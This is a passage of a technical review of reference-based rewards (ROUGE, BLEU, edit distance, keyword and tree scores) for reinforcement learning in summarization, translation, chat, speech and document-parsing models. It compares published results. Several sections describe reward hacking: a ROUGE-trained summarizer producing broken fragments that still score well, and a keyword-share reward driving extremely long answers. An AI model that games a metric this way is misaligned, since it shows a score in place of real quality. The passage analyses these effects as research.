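| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and by far the worst readability. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken sentences. One about the racing driver Jenson Button opens with two good sentences, later continues "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends in single words and stray periods. That summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. ROUGE-L doesn't check whether the words between two periods form a sentence, so fragments can earn credit. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length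 and often stopped mid-sentence.

Adding the supervised objective fixed the fragments and kept part of the ROUGE gain. The supervised objective gives low probability to text unlike any reference, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting model. Raters slightly preferred the mixed model to the supervised one, though Paulus and colleagues report no margins of error. In their abstract, they present the reward-only model's score of 41.16 as the main result, then cite the human ratings, which favored the mixed model.

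*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) omits the reward-only model's scores from its comparison because that model's output is hard to read. Its own system uses reinforcement learning to select sentences from the article, then rewrites them. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE for both training and evaluation probably amplifies the metric's flaws, since the system can raise its score at the expense of the fluency it learned from references.

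### The peakiness argument

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned an assumption behind all these studies, that the models improved on the metric because the reward signalled which outputs were better. A trained translation model already puts most of its probability on a few next tokens, so it samples almost no others. If rewards are never negative, each update raises the probability of the tokens the model sampled. Likely tokens then become likelier, even when a better one has a lower probability. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

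Training can make an already likely token more likely even when the reward carries no information. Suppose a token has a probability of 90% and every sample earns a reward of 1. When the model samples that token, the update raises its raw score (the number that the network converts into a probability) by 0.1 units. When the model samples something else, which happens one time in ten, the token's raw score falls by 0.9 units. The average change is zero, but most updates raise the score. If a context appears only a few times in training, the rare large correction may never happen. With GRPO, a constant reward would have no effect, because every advantage would be zero.

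Choshen and colleagues first simulated the last layer of a translation model, which chooses among 30,715 tokens, using starting probabilities from a real model. With a constant reward of 1, a single update lowered the average entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, from 2.9 to 2.85. In another simulation, the reward was 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten initially most probable tokens, and 0 for all others. The target became the most probable token within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, roughly the number in a real training run. Learning was otherwise easier than in real training, since the reward had no noise and the learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one.

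They then trained a German-to-English translator with BLEU as the reward, and again with a constant reward of 1.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.31 |
| BLEU reward | 30.73 |
| Constant reward | 30.72 |

With the BLEU reward, entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Some reference tokens moved from second place to first, but the other top ranks changed little. When the original model did not rank the reference token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time, which was too low for training to correct in the simulation. Choshen and colleagues concluded that gains in BLEU "may partially result" from effects unrelated to the reward.

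They also proved that minimum risk training, as Shen and colleagues and others used it, doesn't maximize the expected reward. Because it rescales probabilities within each sampled set, its updates can settle at the wrong point. In their example, a one-parameter model does best at 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295, where the expected reward is 0.560 instead of 0.5625. The proof therefore doesn't show that the flaw matters much in practice.

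### The reply

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that the translator in the earlier experiment had little left to learn. They compared two German-to-English models, both trained further on transcripts of talks with BLEU as the reward. One had already been trained on those talks, while the other had been trained on WMT competition data and had to adapt. The table gives BLEU on unseen talks, and the last column shows how much the average probability of the top token rose in the adapting model.

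| Further training | Model trained on talks | Model trained on WMT data | Rise in top token's probability (WMT model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

For the adapting model, the constant reward increased peakiness the most but did not improve the score. The final score matches the starting score, probably because BLEU fell during training and the evaluation used the best version, which was the original model. At a tenth of the learning rate, the constant reward added 0.09 points. Informative rewards added between 2.3 and 6.7 points. Peakiness alone therefore can't explain the gains.

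Subtracting the average reward helped because it let the model move away from poor samples. Choshen and colleagues, however, had found that subtracting a constant to center the rewards on zero stopped their model from learning. They took this as a sign that something other than the reward was affecting training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results suggest that the failure was specific to that setup.

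Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied how widely the model sampled. For the model trained on talks, wider sampling roughly halved the increase in peakiness and left BLEU almost unchanged. It also moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, which the simulation had suggested would be nearly impossible. The adapting model scored higher with narrower sampling, which also made it peakier. They attribute the higher score to the model's unfamiliarity with the new material, where wide sampling mostly produces bad translations. Peakiness may still have contributed to the gain.

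These results contradict the claims that the reward hardly matters and that low-ranked tokens cannot rise. The proof about minimum risk training still holds, although the method produced the highest BLEU of any reward-based run in both settings. Choshen and colleagues' warning about small gains also still applies. Kiegeland and Kreutzer concede that reinforcement learning adds little when a model has already learned the training data, and that this might explain why a constant reward did as well as BLEU. Their constant-reward run on the talks model is inconclusive because it barely increased peakiness and so hardly tested the effect. When a model has already learned its training data, a gain of half a BLEU point is weak evidence that it has learned from its reward, and a run with a constant reward is a simple way to check.

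Both sides measured success only in BLEU, so their dispute is about what raises the score, and whether readers would notice the difference remains open. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also fine-tuned the adapting model directly on the reference translations of the talks, and it reached 29.38 BLEU, higher than any run with a reward. They used BLEU as a reward to simulate human feedback where no references exist. A developer who can compute BLEU already has references, and in this test supervised fine-tuning on them produced a higher score than using them to compute a reward.

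## BLEU as a reward for large language models

Since Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment, developers have begun training from large language models that already write fluently, and a stronger model can now supply a reference for almost any prompt. Chang and colleagues built a training method, BLEUBERI, to test whether BLEU can replace a reward model under these conditions. They tried it on chat assistants, an unlikely use for BLEU because a request for a poem or for travel advice has many good answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) gives the usual view that reference-based scores are easy to apply but correlate poorly with human preferences on long outputs.

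### Agreement with chatbot users

The first test used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and pick the better answer. Chang and colleagues had other language models write references, computed both answers' BLEU scores against those references, and counted how often the user had picked the higher-scoring answer.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
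|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its detailed results. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU is close behind the reward model by either figure.

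Reference quality matters. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, while references from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B made BLEU a worse guide than length. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long.

BLEU does better as a reward for large language models than its record in translation would suggest, partly because good chat answers often share names, numbers and layout. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer that matched the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other answer scored 0.10. On a set of 18,219 prompts, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on reasoning and mathematics. Mathematics is harder for BLEU because equivalent answers such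 as "0.5" and "one half" can have no words in common.

The test was also easier than ranking the similar outputs of a GRPO group, because the two answers usually came from different chatbots and the researchers had removed every pair that users called a tie.

The reference answers are essential. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) evaluates a word-overlap score that compares the answer with the prompt instead, which would avoid the need to write references. A word-for-word copy of the prompt would get a perfect score. Using the score to choose among sampled answers worked poorly, and on two of four benchmarks the chosen answers got worse as the number of samples grew.

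### Training on the hardest prompts

Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tülu 3, a public collection of prompts with reference answers. People wrote about 45% of these references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers had the starting model answer every prompt and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. They then trained the model on these prompts once with GRPO, using eight outputs per prompt and four prompts per update, for 1,250 updates.

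The choice of prompts made a large difference. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four chat benchmarks was as follows.

| Prompts used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 |
| Highest starting BLEU | 33.4 |
| Middling starting BLEU | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Lowest starting BLEU | 45.3 |

Training with BLEU on the easiest prompts left the model slightly worse than when it started, although the paper describes BLEU training as an improvement in all of these setups. The hardest prompts probably include many that the starting model failed to answer at all. In one example from the paper, the user asked for headlines about bio-energy and the model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. A relevant answer would easily get a higher BLEU score than that, whereas the scores of two decent answers to an easy prompt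 may differ only because of chance differences in wording.

The main comparison used the 5,000 hardest prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers on all four benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
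| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU scored within 1.3 points of training with the reward model and well above one pass of SFT. But one pass of SFT makes only about 156 updates. With 1,250 updates, SFT overtook BLEU on both Qwen models, even though each SFT update takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate 32 outputs first. The results therefore support using BLEU in place of a reward model more strongly than they support using it to learn from references.

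The result for Llama is weaker. The base Llama-3.1-8B could barely handle chat prompts, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on all 50,000 references. The table's starting score is for that fine-tuned version. Training with BLEU as the reward then added 3.1 points, less than the 4.1 from one more pass of SFT, and the model remained 7.9 points below Meta's chat version.

The random reward is a control that gives each output a number between 0 and 1 regardless of its text. It serves the same purpose as the constant reward in Choshen and colleagues' experiment. Other researchers had found that random rewards improved some Qwen models' performance in mathematics, so BLEU's gains might have come from the training procedure alone. That is unlikely, because with random rewards Qwen2.5-7B gained only one point and Qwen2.5-3B lost more than four.

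Chang and colleagues also replaced the Tülu 3 references with ones from current language models. Generating references from four models for 50,000 prompts cost about $350. With 1,000 hard prompts, training on Claude's references led to an average score of 42.4 and on o4-mini's to 42.9, compared with 45.3 for the original references and 44.2 for five references together. Gemini's references led to 34.6, no better than without training. They averaged 670 tokens, but training cut outputs off at 512, so even an output that closely imitated them would usually have incurred the brevity penalty.

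A reward's agreement with users only loosely predicted its success in training, with a correlation of 0.34 across the five models that wrote references. Averaging BLEU with the reward model's score matched users' choices better than either did alone, but training on the average gave 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone.

### What the BLEU-trained models write

Chang and colleagues found that training on BLEU did not teach models to scatter likely phrases through their answers, a risk suggested by the early captioning models that ended captions in "with a". Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 686 tokens after BLEU training, 947 after one pass of SFT, and 554 after training with the reward model. The BLEU-trained model also repeated phrases less than the SFT model did. On creative tasks, it scored 66.7, and the model trained with the reward model scored 67.2.

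After BLEU training, Qwen2.5-7B opened 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and Qwen2.5-3B opened 52% that way. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the phrase, so BLEU gave almost no reward for it. Training with the reward model produced "Sure!" even more often. The researchers attribute this to GRPO amplifying slight tendencies the model already has, which resembles the peakiness effect from the translation debate.

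To measure factual accuracy, they used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. The score depends on both the share of claims that the results support and whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Question set | SFT, one pass | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
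| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model led on two sets and tied on the third. The margins are small, and VeriScore doesn't check whether the answer is right overall. Asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong birth date and wrongly said she was still alive in October 2023. The answer still earned credit for saying, among other things, that she had seen social changes in her lifetime. VeriScore counted the claim that she "lived through the Great Depression" as correct, but not the claim that she "has lived through" it.

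In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model answer in the remaining 47.5%. If that annotator called more than six pairs a tie, they preferred the reward-model answer more often than the BLEU answer. The result rules out an obvious loss of quality, but it is too imprecise to establish that the two versions are equally good.

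### Ordered keywords instead of n-grams

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* and got a worse result for BLEU. They used BLEU as a baseline for their own reward, RLVRR, which also compares outputs with references. The table shows averages over five chat and instruction-following benchmarks. These averages are not on the same scale as Chang and colleagues', because the benchmarks differ and one of them, MT-Bench, is averaged here as a score out of 10 alongside percentages.

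| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.6 | 9.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 31.6 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| SFT, same 10,000 prompts | 36.3 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 39.8 | 31.1 | 46.3 |

The Qwen models trained with BLEU still scored far higher than those trained with random rewards, but lower than those trained with SFT or the reward model. BLEU slightly harmed the Llama model, which Meta had already trained for chat. The random reward ruined that model, so noise alone can seriously damage a well-trained policy.

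RLVRR scores content and style separately. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer to each prompt must cover. For each point it then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference, about 15% of the text in total. During training, ordinary code finds those keywords in the output and keeps them in order, including repeats. The score for one key point is

length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer keyword list

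where, as in ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is the longest series found in both lists in the same order. The content score is the average over all key points. With several references, each key point takes its best match.

Suppose the question is whether Facebook changed its name, and the keywords for one key point are, in order, "Meta Platforms", "October 2021" and "metaverse". An output that mentions the date first, the new name second and "metaverse" last has two of the three keywords in the right order, so it scores 2/3. If it then repeats "Meta Platforms" three more times, its keyword list grows to six and the score falls to 2/6, so the denominator discourages keyword stuffing. If a second key point scores 1, the content score for the first version is 0.83.

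For style, GPT-4o-mini uses the reference to write a few short Python checks, such as whether the answer has a similar length or uses a bulleted list. It gives the checks weights that add up to 1. An output that passes checks with weights 0.5 and 0.3 but fails one with weight 0.2 has a style score of 0.8. The reward is the average of the content and style scores, here 0.82. A language model writes the rules, but they stay fixed throughout training and no network scores the outputs.

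Removing parts of the method one at a time showed which of them matter. The figures are averages for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Version of the reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| No style checks | 28.3 |
| Words picked at random instead of keywords | 27.0 |
| No content score | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, in any order | 17.8 |

The result in the last row clearly comes from rewarding only the share of keywords that appeared, which led the model to write extremely long answers to include as many as possible. The content score alone, at 28.3, nearly matched the reward model's 28.8 and beat BLEU's 23.8. BLEU gives a match on "it is important to" at least as much credit as a match on the one fact the user wanted, and choosing keywords avoids that. Even randomly picked words did better than BLEU, although that version also had the style checks.

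Jiang and colleagues give an example of the danger of partial matches. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the small BLEU-trained model wrote a long answer that mentioned October 2021 and a planned new brand, but said the legal name had stayed the same. The version trained with a reward model was also wrong, while the SFT version gave the correct name in one sentence. Checking only for keywords wouldn't reliably catch this kind of error, since an answer can contain every keyword and still deny the fact that connects them.

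Chang and colleagues found that BLEU scored an answer up to 48 times faster than the smaller reward model. But using BLEU shortens training much less, because most of a training step is spent generating outputs and updating the weights. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, a step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with a reward model.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and eight outputs per prompt, but most other settings differed.

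| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 with the lowest starting BLEU | 10,000 chosen at random |
| References | Part human, part language models | GPT-4o-mini |
| Longest output in training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| GRPO learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size | 32 | 128 |
| SFT | One pass, low learning rate | Three passes, learning rate four times as high |
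| Benchmarks | MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, WildBench | MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval, FollowBench |

Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, allows a more direct comparison because both teams used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the model's answers against answers from the same older version of GPT-4.

| Qwen2.5-7B on Arena-Hard | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
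|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| SFT | 22.1 (31.4 with 1,250 updates) | 53.2 |
| BLEU reward | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| Reward model | 29.8 | 53.5 |

The starting scores show that the test conditions differed. Even so, BLEU produced a higher score in the second study than in the first, so it didn't fail there, but the other methods improved even more.

The SFT result is fairly simple to explain. Jiang and colleagues used twice as many references, all from one capable model, and trained for three passes at a higher learning rate. Chang and colleagues' longer SFT run had also caught up with BLEU. In both studies, SFT with enough training was at least as good as BLEU on the Qwen models.

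The reward model's result is harder to explain, because it doesn't use references. Jiang and colleagues used a newer reward model, which topped a leading test of reward models in September 2025. They also allowed longer outputs, and answers kept getting longer in training with their reward model, which a judge may like. Length can't be the whole explanation, since BLEU also scored much lower (19.9 to 32.8) on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. On IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether answers obey explicit constraints, the gap was less than four points.

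Prompt selection is the most likely reason for the rest of the difference. In Chang and colleagues' test, training with BLEU on random prompts scored 4.6 points lower than training on the hardest ones, and Jiang and colleagues used random prompts. Jiang and colleagues also made fewer updates. Their 10,000 prompts come to 625 updates if the batch size of 128 refers to outputs, or 78 if it refers to prompts, compared with 1,250 in Chang and colleagues' study. Errors in a noisy reward take many updates to average out, so a short run may hurt training with BLEU more than training with a reward model. Training with BLEU on the hardest of Jiang and colleagues' prompts would test whether prompt selection explains the difference.

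### Translation with BLEU and a learned metric

Feng and colleagues compared BLEU with the learned metric COMETKiwi as rewards for translation, under the same settings. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 English and Chinese examples, using either score or their sum as the reward. Each cell in the table gives the BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET scores, in that order. XCOMET is a learned metric that none of the rewards included.

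| Qwen2.5-7B | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.23 / 68.27 / 84.99 | 31.14 / 63.38 / 69.83 |
| BLEU reward | 23.56 / 65.35 / 82.12 | 40.11 / 64.57 / 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi reward | 16.62 / 71.66 / 86.07 | 23.07 / 72.07 / 79.37 |
| Sum of both | 23.98 / 70.81 / 86.17 | 40.97 / 69.43 / 76.36 |

From Chinese to English, BLEU training raised BLEU by more than five points, while both learned metrics fell. From English to Chinese, BLEU rose by nine points and XCOMET hardly changed. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the reverse pattern, with XCOMET rising from 76.76 to 81.69 from Chinese to English and falling from 67.13 to 65.67 from English to Chinese. A higher BLEU score therefore did little to predict whether XCOMET would improve. A possible reason is that, in the sample translations, the BLEU-trained model translated more literally and stayed close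 to wording that a reference was likely to contain.

COMETKiwi training had the opposite effect on the larger model, raising both learned metrics and lowering BLEU. The XCOMET gain is encouraging but not fully independent evidence, because the two metrics belong to the same family and were trained on similar human ratings. The experiment did not use human raters to check the gain.

Training on the sum of the two rewards produced higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone in all four runs, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, possibly because COMETKiwi still distinguishes good translations from bad ones when none of them shares a long phrase with the reference. BLEU scores in such a group differ mostly by chance, so adding a score that responds to meaning gives the model a useful training signal.

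Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model directly on the human translations. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored 84.80 on XCOMET into English and 74.29 into Chinese, better than the BLEU reward in both directions but worse than the sum. On three language pairs absent from training, including English to Japanese, the BLEU-trained model averaged 76.59 on XCOMET, compared with 78.54 for Qwen's ordinary chat model and 82.43 for the COMETKiwi-trained model. Learning to match the wording of one set of translators evidently didn't carry over well to other languages.

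### Speech models

Factual questions about a recording have a narrower range of good answers than chat prompts do. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as the reward to train IBM's Granite Speech models, which take in audio and write text. The models were trained to answer questions about audiobook passages and to translate spoken English into German.

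| BLEU score | Questions, 2B | Questions, 8B | Translation, 2B | Translation, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.74 | 17.85 | 29.06 | 32.48 |
| SFT | 40.88 | 42.34 | 30.50 | 31.62 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 46.40 | 31.47 | 35.08 |

The BLEU reward beat SFT in every column after the researchers tuned the settings of both methods. It also scored higher on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, which uses a trained network to compare the meanings of words. But all of these measures compare the output with the same reference, and no person rated the answers. Without the KL penalty, training diverged, especially on larger datasets.

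The same team compared five rewards on the question-answering task with the 2B model.

| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 44.90 | 68.56 | 53.35 | 64.88 | 68.48 | 94.45 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 68.87 | 53.45 | 64.76 | 60.65 | 93.54 |
| ROUGE-2 | 37.82 | 68.59 | 54.15 | 65.27 | 58.87 | 93.52 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 68.68 | 53.84 | 65.44 | 59.27 | 93.56 |
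| METEOR | 37.69 | 66.99 | 51.74 | 62.63 | 70.25 | 94.04 |

As with image captions, each reward did best on its own metric. BLEU was the safest choice because training on it gave scores within one point of the best on each version of ROUGE, whereas training on any other reward gave BLEU scores six or seven points below the best. Elmakies and colleagues favor BLEU because it has the highest average across the six columns. It still leads when the BLEU column is excluded, averaging 69.9 against 69.1 for METEOR and about 68 for the ROUGE rewards.

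The researchers also added the reference to each GRPO group as if the model had written it, much as Shen and colleagues had done in minimum risk training. This raised BLEU for translation but lowered it for question answering. The starting model had already learned to translate speech but not to answer questions about it, and they suspect that the reference answers were too different from the model's own for stable training.

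### Documents with markup

A translated software manual has to read correctly and keep its headings, links and button names in the right places. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on manuals in XML, a format that marks the parts of a text with nested tags. It then used GRPO with a reward for structure. The reward counts the insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn the output's tree of tags into the reference's, divides that count by the size of the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1. An output that isn't valid XML gets −0.1.

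The share of documents with exactly the right structure rose by 3.7 percentage points over SFT, averaged over four translation directions between English and Chinese or Japanese. This is about 7 of the 190 test documents in each direction. BLEU on the text alone rose by 0.2 points and COMET hardly changed, so the structure improved without making the translation worse. One annotator compared 60 rendered Japanese pages from the new system with those from a model that had only seen examples in its prompt, and preferred the new system on 29 pages and the prompted model on 13. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of SFT.

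Song and colleagues then tried other rewards in place of the tree score. Rewarding BLEU on the text raised BLEU the most, and rewarding an exact match with the reference's structure produced the most exact matches. Rewarding the average chrF of the text inside each correctly placed tag improved both translation and structure. Rewarding valid XML alone made both worse. That reward ignores the reference, and about 95% of the fine-tuned model's outputs were already valid. At that rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no invalid output, and the model would learn nothing from them.

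## Edit distance as a reward for transcription, code and lettering in images

Song and colleagues could check the tags in a translated manual against a reference because only one arrangement of tags was correct. A scanned page likewise has only one correct transcription, apart from some freedom in spacing and markup, and a picture of a shop sign should show exactly the words in the prompt. For such tasks, developers usually choose edit distance over BLEU because it measures how many corrections the output needs.

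### Counting the edits

The standard version is Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character edits that turn one string into another. Trying every possible series of edits would take far too long, so programs work up from the beginnings of the two strings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the output y and the first j characters of the reference z. If one piece is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

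- D(i − 1, j) + 1, for deleting the output's last character
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, for inserting the reference's last character
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two last characters differ, for keeping or substituting the last character

For the output "kitten" and the reference "sitting", the rule fills in this table row by row.

| | – | s | i | t | t | i | n | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
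| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| k | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| i | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| t | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| n | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The last cell holds the answer, 3. The edits are "s" for "k", "i" for "e", and an added "g". To get a reward, developers usually divide the distance by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1:

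reward = 1 − D / max(length of output, length of reference)

Here that gives 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The distance can't exceed the length of the longer string, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. An empty output gets 0, and the formula needs neither smoothing nor a brevity penalty.

Edit distance is as blind to meaning as BLEU. Suppose the reference is "The dose is 100 mg".

| Output | Edits | Reward |
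|---|---|---|
| The dose is 100 mg | 0 | 1.00 |
| The dose is 10 mg | 1 | 0.94 |
| The dosage is 100 mg | 2 | 0.90 |
| Dose: 100 mg | 8 | 0.56 |

Edit distance penalizes a tenfold error in the dose less than a harmless change of word, and it scores the shortest correct version far below both. This ranking would be useless for a chat assistant but is less bad for a transcriber, because the last three outputs all differ from what is on the page and the exact copy still scores highest. The problem is that the size of the penalty depends on how many characters are wrong, not on how the error would affect a reader.

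In GRPO, the effect of a wrong dose depends on what else varies in the group. If three of four outputs are perfect and the fourth omits a zero from the dose, dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.06 gap in reward into an advantage of −1.73 for the fourth. But on a page of 3,000 characters, the missing zero changes the reward by only 0.0003. If the outputs also differ by 30 characters of spacing and hyphenation, those differences almost entirely determine which outputs become more probable.

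### Partial credit and exact matches

In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, the target was a 68-character line beginning "life is like a box of chocolates". A model that wrote only those words would get 0 from the exact-match reward and 0.47 from the edit-distance reward. The table lists both rewards for all four models.

| Model | Samples with the quotation before training | After exact-match reward | After edit-distance reward |
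|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Partial credit made the most difference to models that already produced the quotation once in a few hundred samples. Qwen2-7B produced it often enough to learn from either reward. Qwen3-8B learned from neither, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can produce behavior with almost no support in the starting model. At least in this task, edit distance needed some support to work, probably because two unrelated English sentences share some letters and spaces by chance. Among outputs that are nowhere near the quotation, a higher score mostly reflects more chance matches or a more suitable length, so reinforcing those outputs brings the model no closer to the quotation.

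An older method avoids this by not sampling from the model. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi et al., 2016) randomly edits the reference and trains the model to reproduce the result, as in SFT. A string at edit distance D from the reference gets a weight proportional to exp(−D/τ), where the temperature τ sets how far the samples stray from the reference. These weights have the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, except that they don't include the starting model's probabilities.

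The number of possible strings grows quickly with edit distance. With an alphabet of 30 symbols and only substitutions, the sentence about the dose has 522 neighbors at distance one and more than 128,000 at distance two. The method therefore first samples how many edits to make, taking these counts into account, and then samples the edits. Norouzi and colleagues reported gains over ordinary supervised training in speech recognition and translation. Because the model always trains on text close to the reference, it can learn from a random start, which REINFORCE could not do in Ranzato and colleagues' experiments. But the targets are corrupted, and an error that changes the dose to "10 mg" is as likely as a harmless one.

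### Transcribing scanned documents

Document parsing is the largest recent use of edit distance as a reward. A model converts an image of a page to text, with headings, tables and formulas in a markup language. *Infinity-Parser* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 43,000 pages using GRPO, with eight outputs per page.

Their reward first pairs up the paragraphs of the output with those of the reference, using an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching. It then adds three terms:

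- text: the average of 1 − D/max length over the matched pairs
- count: 1 minus the difference in the number of paragraphs, divided by the number in the reference
- order: 1 minus the share of paragraph pairs that come in the wrong order

On a page with paragraphs 1 to 3 in the left column and 4 to 6 in the right, a model that reads straight across the columns writes them in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Every paragraph is correct and none is missing, so the text and count terms are both 1. Three of the 15 pairs are out of order (4 before 2, 4 before 3, and 5 before 3), which makes the order term 0.8 and the total 2.8 out of 3. A plain edit distance over the page would count the displaced paragraphs as deletions and insertions, and the same output would lose roughly half its score.

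The researchers added the terms one at a time. The table gives edit distance (lower is better) on OmniDocBench, a test set of varied document pages. The last column gives the average over nine types of document.

| Training | English pages | Chinese pages | Average over types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 | 0.183 |
| SFT | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.159 |
| Text term | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
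| Text and count | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| Text, count and order | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.104 |
| SFT, then all three | 0.163 | 0.195 | 0.092 |

Edit distance alone accounted for well over half of the total improvement on English and Chinese pages, and it beat SFT on the same 43,000 pages. With BLEU on chat prompts, by contrast, SFT with enough training was at least as good on the Qwen models. One reason may be that a page has one correct transcription, whereas a chat prompt has many good replies. But every run here made only one pass through the data, which Chang and colleagues found badly understates SFT, so a longer SFT run would have been a fairer comparison.

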